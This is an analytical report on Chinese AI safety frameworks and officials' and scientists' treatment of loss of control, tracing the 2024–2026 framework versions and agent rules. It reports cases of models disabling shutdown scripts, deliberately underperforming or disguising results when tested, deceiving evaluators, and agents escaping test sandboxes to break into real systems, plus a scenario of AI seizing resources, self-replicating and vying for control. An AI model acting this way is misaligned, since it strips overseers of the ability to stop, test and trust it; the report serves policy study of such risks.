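# Loss of Control and Catastrophic AI Risk in China's Official Frameworks and Scientists' Statements

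## The documents, the bodies behind them and the main terms

The AI Safety Governance Framework is an official Chinese document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes measures against them. A national standards committee, TC260, issued it in September 2024 and has published a new version each September since. Most of the risks it lists are familiar, such as biased output, leaked data and fraud. But according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first version also said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and end up competing with humans for control. Leading Chinese scientists have signed similar warnings, and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

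Judging how seriously the Chinese authorities mean the passage about competing for control requires knowing who wrote it, whom it binds and what its terms mean. The passage appears in a document without legal force. China's binding rules on AI have so far dealt mainly with political content, and the Chinese word translated as "safety" in the document's title has a much broader meaning than the English one.

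### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart. In *此安全非彼安全*, which urges Chinese computer scientists to adopt a second word, Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns damage that a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns damage that something in those surroundings may do to the system. Safety engineers look for failures, design limits and foreseeable mistakes, whereas security engineers assume an opponent and look for routes of attack.

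Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a remedy for every hazard they identified. The claim no longer holds once an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the car's perception thresholds. A reviewer told only of an "anquan problem" may ask for more hazard analysis instead of a threat model. Zhao would keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security, but only in new papers and textbooks, since the titles of Chinese laws and standards already use anquan for both.

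English translations of the same Chinese word vary between "safety" and "security". TC260's own English title for the framework uses "Safety", while China Daily (2024) called the first version a framework on "artificial intelligence security". DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) also uses "security" in translating an earlier text. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, uses "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

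Translating anquan as only "safety" or only "security" is misleading, because English readers associate the first with accidents and runaway machines and the second with hackers and spies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses anquan for all of these, as well as for models that invent facts, output that breaks Chinese content law, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. It sorts risks by origin into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, application risks, which come from its use, and derivative risks, which come from its wider effects on society and humanity. The first version had only inherent and application risks, according to the summary in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

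Some critics take the breadth of the word as a sign of officials' real priorities. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to official AI safety, and that parts of it would count as unsafe in a freer society. That describes the content standards well but the frameworks less well, because the frameworks also list weapons and loss of control among the risks. The word's presence in a document's title is poor evidence either way, so a reader has to look at the individual risks the document lists.

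### Loss of control, misuse and social stability

Loss of control (失控, shikong) means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A small example is a model that is ordered to shut down but disables the shutdown script and keeps working. TC260 cites industry reports of this behavior in Framework 3.0.

Chinese authors have not settled on their own definition of loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes this gap and proposes that loss of control occurs when a system does not run according to the goals humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively supervise its running and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very broad and covers errors that are not catastrophic, such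 as a navigation program sending a driver to the wrong town.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, also borrows two tests from international law on a state's responsibility for armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group when it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By that analogy, a company could have overall control of an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps) but lack effective control of a particular action the agent took.

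That second, smaller failure is close to what Chinese regulators now call operational loss of control, in which an agent already in use oversteps its permissions or instructions. This is a much narrower idea than an AI that competes with humanity for control. The phrase comes from a May 2026 policy. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller version of the same news report, attributes the policy to the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry.

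Misuse means that a person uses AI to cause harm, for instance when an extremist gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The 2025 framework lists this danger under the heading "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. The heading uses shikong, the same word used for AI escaping human control, but here it refers to people obtaining dangerous knowledge. Counting how often shikong occurs in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate official concern about AI escaping human control.

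A social-stability risk is a threat to public order, ideology, public opinion or employment. The term includes illegal or politically forbidden content, such as a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party's monopoly on power. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, whether a terrorist or an uncontrolled system causes it, so it can overlap with the other terms.

### Which texts bind anyone

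Laws and binding regulations have the most force. China has statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and rules on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A general AI law is still some way off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), finds that the binding rules have been mainly a means of controlling politically sensitive content, and that concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have had less influence on them.

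National standards rank below the laws, and some are mandatory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated one draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and its standards arm as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The translators say it deals primarily with content that the Party finds objectionable. A mandatory standard on AI agent safety is being drafted. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

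The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) also issues technical documents under its own name, which vary in how binding they are. According to CSET, its requirements for generative AI services name more than 30 risks, include instructions on how a model should answer questions about China's political system, and set out procedures that companies must adopt. The AI Safety Governance Frameworks (1.0 of 2024, 2.0 of 2025 and 3.0 of 2026) are also TC260 technical documents, but they are only guidance, and companies can ignore them without breaking the law.

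Non-binding documents can still have practical effects. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a jurist at the China University of Political Science and Law, accepted that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory law but called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against when supervising them. He added that firms that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from customers. This is one scholar's expectation and creates no duty, but it describes a familiar way for guidance to gain force.

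TC260's next steps are firmer evidence that a risk named in a framework can make its way into binding rules. Four months after Framework 1.0, it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. The labelling standards were the first to take effect, however, and loss of control had not yet reached that stage.

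Reports from research institutes are not binding. The most prominent institute is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry and writes mainly for companies. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) gives them a practical scheme for managing AI risk. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how CAICT and two other institutes test models for risks ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on dangerous chemicals. They warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. All three institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China abroad and does no testing of its own.

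Leaders' speeches fall outside this order. They have no legal force, but officials take direction from them. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response systems. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document up to then. Within a year and a half, the same three items had passed into technical guidance, as part of the fifth principle of Framework 3.0, on preventing loss of control.

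Scientists' joint statements have no authority beyond the reputations of the people who sign them. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024, one of these meetings produced the Beijing consensus on red lines (behaviours to forbid outright). English readers get much of what they know about this scientific debate from Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety research and also tests models. Concordia AI also takes part in the debate, and Tse handed its 2023 report to other guests at the British AI Safety Summit.

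### Who drafts the frameworks, and why every year

The CAC guides work on the framework and TC260 publishes it. Sheehan and Singer place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre, under the CAC. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of version 2.0. For 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, puts the total at 26 institutes, universities and companies. The acknowledgements in 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, so companies help write the framework that regulators may later use to assess them.

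The CAC's position also matters for the wording. China Media Project describes it as directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, and its older job is controlling what people read online. Content is therefore likely to make up a good part of any list of risks drawn up under its guidance. Loss of control also appears on the list, which must be partly due to the technical experts involved.

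Some facts suggest that the frameworks are mainly diplomacy, in which case the passages on loss of control might be there to please foreigners. TC260 says the first framework's purpose is to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and international organisations, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the English text circulated by SESEC, Europe's standards expert in China. Every version has an official English translation. The day after version 3.0 was released, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings of human extinction, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

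Sheehan and Singer still judge 2.0 to be primarily a domestic document. The CAC released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, while a week later China presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly. The standards that followed 1.0 were also Chinese standards for Chinese developers. Their reading seems the better one, since a text written for show would hardly need a follow-up plan of technical standards.

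Officially, the framework is revised every year because the technology changes quickly. In the preface to 3.0, the drafters write that over the past year AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that this brings new risks. Wen calls the rhythm "small steps, fast run" (小步快跑). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter commentary on 2.0, adds an institutional motive, which is that annual updates let the CAC keep its influence without making new binding law, something it has not hurried to do since its rules on generative AI. Both reasons can be true. Annual revision also makes it easy to add a new risk, since the drafters can rewrite or drop it a year later, so a passage that has stayed through two revisions deserves more attention than a new one.

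The series begins with Xi's initiative, which CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) dates to October 2023.

| Date | Document or event | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | Political statement |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China and other governments | International declaration, not binding |
| March 2024 | Beijing consensus on red lines | IDAIS | Scientists' statement |
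| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Communist Party Central Committee | Party policy |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
| January 2025 | Draft AI Safety Standards System | TC260 | Plan for standards |
| April 2025 | Study session on AI | Politburo | Party policy |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | CAC, economic planner, industry ministry | Government policy |
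| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi Jinping | Political statement |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance |

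## Uncontrollable AI in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks

Framework 1.0 has one sentence on AI competing with humans for control. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", it says that, with AI developing fast, there is a risk that AI will acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. This wording follows the official English version, in the copy circulated by SESEC.

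The Chinese text appears to be more guarded than the official English translation. Reuters, in a report NDTV carried in September 2026, describes the scenario as one that "could not be ruled out", and describes AI as competing with humans for control rather than trying to seize it. "Could not be ruled out" is weaker than the official translation's "there is a risk", because it means only that the scenario is not impossible. The Chinese text is the original, so it is safer to attribute only the weaker claim to TC260.

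The sentence had a forerunner earlier in 2024, when the same committee told providers of generative AI to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes this instruction. The September framework dropped deception and self-modification and added acquiring resources, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Dropping deception is odd, because people cannot easily correct a system that deceives them. Without it, the 2024 scenario doesn't explain how an AI would get past the people watching it.

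### What each step means and whether it needs the one before

"External resources" most naturally means things the system's operators did not give it, such as computing power, money, accounts or data. For example, a company's AI agent, asked to finish a large calculation, might rent extra servers with the company's payment card without approval. This requires a network connection and a means of payment, but no other part of the scenario. It may also be fairly harmless if someone notices the charge.

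Self-replication means that the system makes a separate working copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps. The copy has to run somewhere, so replication does need resources, but a machine with spare memory may be enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that tests models for this and other dangers, divides the risk into three components:

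- the environment, meaning the computing resources, network, access controls and boundaries around the system
- the threat source, meaning whatever makes the system depart from what people intended, such as a badly specified goal or weak oversight
- the capability, such as skill in coding and reasoning.

On this analysis, a very capable model in a well-sealed environment should achieve little. The dependence can also work in the other direction, since copies on several machines could gather more resources than a single system.

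Self-awareness does not follow from either of these. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades without being aware of anything. TC260 does not define self-awareness in 1.0, and the term has at least two meanings. One is consciousness, meaning that the system has experiences. Another, weaker meaning is that the system holds and uses information about itself, for example that it is an AI model, that its developers are testing it and that they can shut it down. Researchers can test for the weaker kind by observing behavior, but consciousness is much harder to establish.

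*AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of research on such capabilities, supports the view that awareness increases the danger but is not required for it. An agent with no malice or survival instinct can still make a bad decision on its own because it misunderstands itself. Awareness increases the danger because it lets the system plan around human controls. If this is right, readers can take the rest of TC260's sentence seriously without first settling whether machines can be conscious.

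The term "self-awareness" attracts most of the attention. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily report on the framework's second version, introduces the loss-of-control scenario as a warning about self-awareness, and Geopolitechs shortens the scenario to AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. This is unfortunate because readers who think conscious machines are a fantasy may also dismiss resource acquisition and self-replication, which engineers can observe.

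Seeking external power presumably means seeking more authority or influence over people, institutions or other systems than a task requires. To do this, a system needs a goal that power would help it reach, and a great many goals fit that description. An AI that advises officials might gain influence without extra servers or copies of itself, though both would be useful.

Competing with humans for control is the outcome in TC260's list, and it depends on the other items more than any of them depends on the rest. It also depends on people failing to stop the system, which TC260 leaves out. Tsinghua CISS's definition of loss of control has two conditions: the system departs from human goals, and people are unable to supervise it and intervene. TC260's sentence deals almost entirely with the first. An AI that rents servers and copies itself is misbehaving, but people have not lost control of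 it if an engineer can still switch off every copy.

It therefore makes more sense to read the passage as a list of ingredients than as a chain of causes. The English grammar fits this reading, since the items are separated only by commas, without a "then".

### Its place in the 2024 list and the countermeasure attached

Framework 1.0 lists uncontrollable AI last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order, and last among all 26 of its risks. This position is only weak evidence of low priority, because the list moves from algorithms and data to society, and any list in that order would end with a contest between AI and humanity.

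Its classification as an application risk is harder to justify. The drafters introduce the list by tracing risks to technical flaws and to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI". But an AI could seek power for itself without anyone misusing it, and if the cause is a fault in how developers trained it, the risk belongs among the inherent ones.

"Loss of control" also has a more ordinary meaning in the entry on real-world risks, which lists it among the failures that improper use or an outside attack could cause in systems for finance, energy, traffic and medical diagnosis. An example would be a self-driving car that stops responding to its controls, rather than an AI that seeks power.

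A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control measures. Key sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health. The measure would help if the AI running part of a power grid went wrong, but it would not cover a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory before any key sector had adopted it. The table also lists the measure for challenges to the social order, so the drafters did not design it specifically for an AI that escapes control.

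Broader governance measures apply to all the application risks. The most relevant is tiered management, under which the authorities would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold". The text gives no figure for the threshold.

Some of the advice elsewhere in Framework 1.0 would also help. It asks developers for reliable alignment algorithms, which are methods of making a system's behavior fit human values, and for commercial versions that can revert to an earlier release. It asks users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorization and control, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Together, these measures would make a modest programme against loss of control, but the table does not link them to that scenario.

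### What changed in the 2025 wording

The comparison below uses the official English of 1.0 and Jiang's English version of the passage in 2.0.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of certainty | "there is a risk of" | "it cannot be excluded that" |
| Trigger | Fast development of AI technologies | Sudden, "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" |
| Steps | Acquiring resources, self-replicating, becoming self-aware, seeking external power | The same four |
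| Outcome | "attempting to seize control from humans" | "vying with humanity for control" |
| Class of risk | Application risks, under ethics | Derivative risks |
| Related principle | None of the four is specifically about loss of control | Trusted application, preventing loss of control |

The softer tone of the 2025 English text probably comes from the translation, not from greater doubt among the drafters. Reuters describes the 2024 scenario, too, as something that could not be ruled out, and the four steps are unchanged.

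The leap is new in 2.0. According to Jiang, the drafters wrote in the preface that the past year's breakthroughs, including reasoning models, had been "beyond expectation", and the scenario uses almost the same words. That experience may have made them more willing to include an unexpected leap, but this is a guess. How the leap relates to the other items in the scenario is also unclear. Reuters places it before the acquisition of resources, as the initial cause. Jiang's translation has a dash after the leap, so the other items could equally be what the leap consists of.

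A sudden leap in AI abilities makes governance harder. Framework 1.0 adopts "agile governance" as a principle, which means tracking trends closely and adjusting measures swiftly. This approach works if abilities grow gradually and somebody is measuring them, but if they jump between measurements, the safeguards have to be in place already.

Version 2.0 moved the passage to a new class, derivative risks, which 1.0 did not have (Geopolitechs reports that it did, but the text of 1.0 contains only two classes). The new class also covers falling demand for labor, strain on electricity and water supplies, and people's emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. It fits the outcome of uncontrollable AI, since a contest for control would affect all of humanity, but it fits the cause less well, because an AI's tendency to seek power would still come from how people built and trained it.

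The move did not make the scenario much more prominent. Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, written for Science and Technology Daily, summarizes 2.0's risk categories and ends with disinformation, crime and weaponization. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives jobs, energy, bias and threats to education as examples of derivative risks. Neither mentions an AI that competes with humans.

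Lin does report the new principle, as a need for trustworthy applications that avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". TC260 kept the principle in Framework 3.0, where the Chinese is 可信应用、防范失控 (trustworthy applications, preventing loss of control). By itself, shikong (失控, loss of control) could mean anything from a faulty delivery robot to an AI takeover, but the reference to human survival shows that the drafters had more serious failures in mind than a faulty robot.

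Framework 1.0 listed loss of control on this scale as one of 26 risks, with one countermeasure. It has since become a principle that the drafters of every later measure are supposed to consider.

### Grading, human control and emergency stops

According to SESEC, Framework 2.0 also adds a scheme for grading risks, whereas 1.0 had only the concept of grading AI systems. Assessors consider the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and assign one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

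For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs for a few hundred people would presumably get a low risk rating. The same underlying model could get a much higher one if a hospital network used it to choose treatments for millions of patients, because both the scenario and the scale would be different.

For loss of control, the level of intelligence matters most. Scenario and scale describe how people are using a system, and a model that a company is still testing has few users and no sensitive role. Such a model could still gather resources or copy itself, but it would receive a high grade only if regulators gave enough weight to intelligence alone. Sheehan and Singer consider the scheme relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and report that the drafters want each sector's regulators to adopt and adapt it. That is sensible for medicine or finance, but less helpful for a general-purpose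 model in a laboratory, which does not belong to any obvious sector.

An appendix on "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" deals with human control more directly. Its first item calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Jiang reports that the appendix also requires value alignment. Version 1.0 had already called for alignment in its advice to developers and its general governance measures.

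The suggested technical countermeasures include "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In this context, a circuit breaker is usually a mechanism that halts a system automatically when it passes a preset limit, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a steep fall. One-click control presumably lets a person halt the system with a single command. Both are more concrete than the "emergency management and control measures" in version 1.0.

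However, an emergency stop works only on systems connected to it. If an AI had already made a working copy on outside servers, halting the original would leave the copy running. Operators would need to stop the system while it was still acquiring resources, or keep it in an environment where copying was impossible. A circuit breaker also needs a trigger chosen in advance. An unauthorized copy or purchase could serve as one, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would do the same for self-awareness.

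Version 2.0 gives more detailed advice on development and use. It covers each stage of a system's life, whereas 1.0 addressed developers, service providers and users separately. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across research, deployment, operation and use, including being able to roll back to an earlier version during development and keeping logs during operation. Version 1.0 had already asked for rollback in commercial versions. Logs could matter more than rollback, since investigators need them to reconstruct what an agent did and when people could have stepped in.

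### How Chinese experts and Carnegie read the second version

The CAC published expert commentaries on 2.0 on its website. According to Reuters, one presented the new principle as protection against an uncontrolled AI that endangers humanity's survival and development, and raised the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Reuters does not name the writer, but this may well be the commentary by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Jiang reports that Hong used similar wording, writing that the principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control.

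Hong considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, he writes that the framework has brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behavior. Because the first example is misuse, his remark is evidence of official interest in catastrophic risk generally, not just in AI escaping control.

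Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote another commentary on the website. He argued that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In his view, the section on derivative risks goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", meaning struggles over what the public believes. He described the aim as protecting national security and social stability, both usual concerns of the Party, as well as the long-term survival of humanity, and he did not rank the three.

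Wang had some reason to stress this part, since his laboratory had published its own framework on catastrophic AI risks with Concordia AI two months earlier. Neither commentary is policy, and Sheehan and Singer warn that such explainers are not a perfect guide to later regulation. Still, the CAC would be unlikely to have published them on its own Chinese website if it considered the discussion of human survival embarrassing or suitable only for foreign readers.

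Sheehan and Singer, writing for Carnegie in October 2025, find growing concern about loss of control in 2.0. The three main substantive changes they identify are more coverage of open-source models, more coverage of employment and society, and a deeper treatment of catastrophic risks, including loss of control and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They consider it significant that loss of control comes first in the trustworthy-AI appendix. They also suggest a motive particular to China, since an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. If so, officials could find the scenario alarming without accepting any Western theory about superintelligence.

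They do not claim that loss of control has become a leading priority. The document covers nearly thirty risks, and they say the key question is how the Party ranks them. They expect political content to keep ranking first. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice, and that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. They conclude that the detailed work on risks and countermeasures "may be giving real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety.

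This seems about right for 2.0. It adds the principle, the appendix and the emergency stops, which all point in the same direction, and a committee that wanted only a symbolic gesture could have left the 2024 sentence as it was. But these additions are only guidance, and they don't establish whether developers actually build the stops or whether anyone checks.

### A scenario without thresholds, probabilities or dates

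Neither version of the passage specifies when a developer should act. Neither gives an estimate of how likely the scenario is, a date beyond "the future", or a test result that would count as a warning. It is also unclear whether it matters if a model copies itself because a user told it to, or whether renting one server counts as acquiring external resources. Two companies could answer these questions differently and both claim to be following the framework.

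Some Chinese researchers have made related complaints. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that research on AI safety has stayed too close to the ordinary management of social risks and neglected future consequences. Weng uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor and calls for safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundancy, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models are fragmented. It proposes moving from qualitative descriptions to numerical grades by adapting DREAD, a software security method that scores threats on factors such as the damage they do and how easily an attacker can repeat them.

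This risk would be difficult to grade numerically. Nobody has yet seen an AI contend with humanity for control, so any score would rest largely on judgement. A security team scoring a software flaw, by contrast, can reproduce the attack and count the affected users. Jia and colleagues also divide risks into inherent and application risks, with no separate class for derivative risks, where Framework 2.0 lists this one.

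Thresholds for parts of the scenario are more practical, and Chinese organizations had already written some when 2.0 appeared. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the July 2025 framework from the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI as having detailed thresholds for cyber offense, biological threats and loss of control. That framework is also voluntary, but it shows that a lack of know-how alone does not explain why TC260's passage was vague.

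The best reply is that TC260 did not write the passage as an instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places 2.0 among non-binding guidance on categories of risk and countermeasures. In China, such guidance can identify subjects for later standards. For example, 1.0 called for standards on both explicit and implicit labels for AI output, and labeling standards followed. A scenario with no numbers can therefore still be useful if it adds a subject to the committee's agenda.

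People can also prepare for something without knowing its probability, as builders do when they install fire doors without calculating when a building will burn. The burden of adding a one-click stop is small compared with the harm it might prevent, and the stop would also be useful in ordinary breakdowns. The lack of dates matters even less if a leap in intelligence might come without warning.

The missing thresholds are a more serious problem, because a circuit breaker needs a limit to trip it and a grading system needs boundaries between levels. The comparison with labeling is only partly reassuring, because 1.0 had already set out what the labeling standards should cover but did not ask for a standard on self-replication or power-seeking. Its closest request was to grade systems and register those above a threshold, which TC260 followed up after 2.0 by starting to prepare a grading standard.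 That standard will answer much of the objection if it sets a clear boundary for the level of intelligence, but it will not cover models in the laboratory if it grades applications mainly by sector and number of users.

China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on AI agents, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* also reports. The first binding technical requirements on loss of control will therefore probably deal with agents that exceed their permissions, a failure engineers can already write tests for.

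## Agents that overstep in the 2026 framework and rules

Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, treats part of the loss-of-control problem as already present. The two earlier versions described what a future AI might do. Framework 3.0 also lists things that current models have reportedly done, and classes this behavior as a flaw in the technology. Chinese regulators spent the same year writing rules for AI agents. These rules deal with operational loss of control, which is a smaller failure.

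### A self-accelerating trend

The preface to 3.0 contains a sentence on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build AI that is better at improving AI. For example, a model might write better training software, which its developers then use to train a successor that writes better software still. TC260 states that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of this kind, and that people should be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond human prediction and control.

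The preface thus describes the trend as already under way but leaves open whether control will be lost. In 2.0, by contrast, the danger began with a sudden leap in intelligence that might come one day. People can in principle follow a trend as it develops, for instance by tracking how much of a laboratory's research its own models carry out, but the preface gives no such figure. It raises the subject only after automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world, introducing it with "taking a longer view" (更深远地看), so the drafters probably consider it less pressing than those two.

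Under the second principle in TC260's 3.0 framework, regulators should "run alongside" the technology (随行伴跑) and keep adjusting their measures. If AI speeds up its own development through recursive improvement, a framework that its drafters revise once a year could fall behind within months. None of the five principles includes a measure specifically for this, such as a duty to report how much of a new model's development was done by an older model.

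### Behavior that developers have already seen

The most important addition is an inherent risk called "behavior deviating from expectation" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorization, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

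This entry describes acquiring external resources, the first step in the 2024 and 2025 scenario, as an ordinary defect of existing models. It also includes deception, which the 2024 text left out, but not self-replication or self-awareness.

Unlike the older scenario, the entry also gives a cause. A model does these things because they help it finish its task. For example, an agent told to get a program through its quality checks might give itself permission to alter the checks. This explanation makes the danger more plausible and gives engineers something to work on, since they can change how they train and reward a model. It also justifies classifying the entry as an inherent risk.

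A box beside the entry collects reports from the industry. In these reports, some models disabled their shutdown scripts. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done to get a more favorable result. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, used weaknesses or configuration errors in the test environment to break out and intrude into real systems.

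These reports vary in strength as evidence. TC260 attributes them to "individual models" (个别模型) and names no model or developer. Reports of refused shutdowns and hidden abilities often come from experiments designed to elicit such behavior. These experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The intrusions are stronger evidence because they affected systems outside any experiment.

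TC260 concludes that such behavior threatens people's ability to control or interrupt a running system, as well as the validity of safety tests. The threat to testing is particularly serious for China, which, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. These three layers add little if a model can recognize the tests in each of them. Spot checks on products already in use might work better, because the model would have less reason to treat them as tests.

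Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same programme that compliance testing is still incomplete. He said regular professional testing of safety guardrails was among the most urgent gaps to fill.

### The July intrusion and Wang Lihong's warning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TC260 doesn't mention either company, but the last report in its box matches the incident closely.

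Chinese writers have used two different words for the incident. Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) bases its account on a briefing by the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI. According to this account, the agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise, entered another company's system, deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. The headline uses the word yuejie (越界), "crossing the boundary". Fang (2026), in *AI 智能体失控风险*, a commentary for the Economic Observer, uses the stronger shikong (失控), "loss of control", and groups OpenAI's disclosure with similar ones from Anthropic. In the subtitle, Fang links the problem to underlying defects and an imbalance in the industry, and proposes layered governance as the solution.

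In the intrusion, the agents certainly overstepped their instructions. The intrusion was also plainly a loss of control under Tsinghua CISS's broad definition. Under a stricter definition, which requires that people cannot reliably stop the system, it was a loss of control only for as long as nobody was able to stop the agents.

According to The Standard, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models (the most capable ones) that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running a program without letting it affect anything else. Wang's warning closely fits the July events. Two weeks later, TC260 published its box, which describes the same behavior in similar terms.

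The Standard also reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 3.0, TC260 warns that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. A company that discovers a dangerous tendency in such a model after release cannot recall it.

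### Human control and catastrophic risk among the principles

The text under the fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, now begins by calling for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behavior (智能体行为失控). It ends by calling on everyone to guard against misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control, which closely follows Xi's wording in July.

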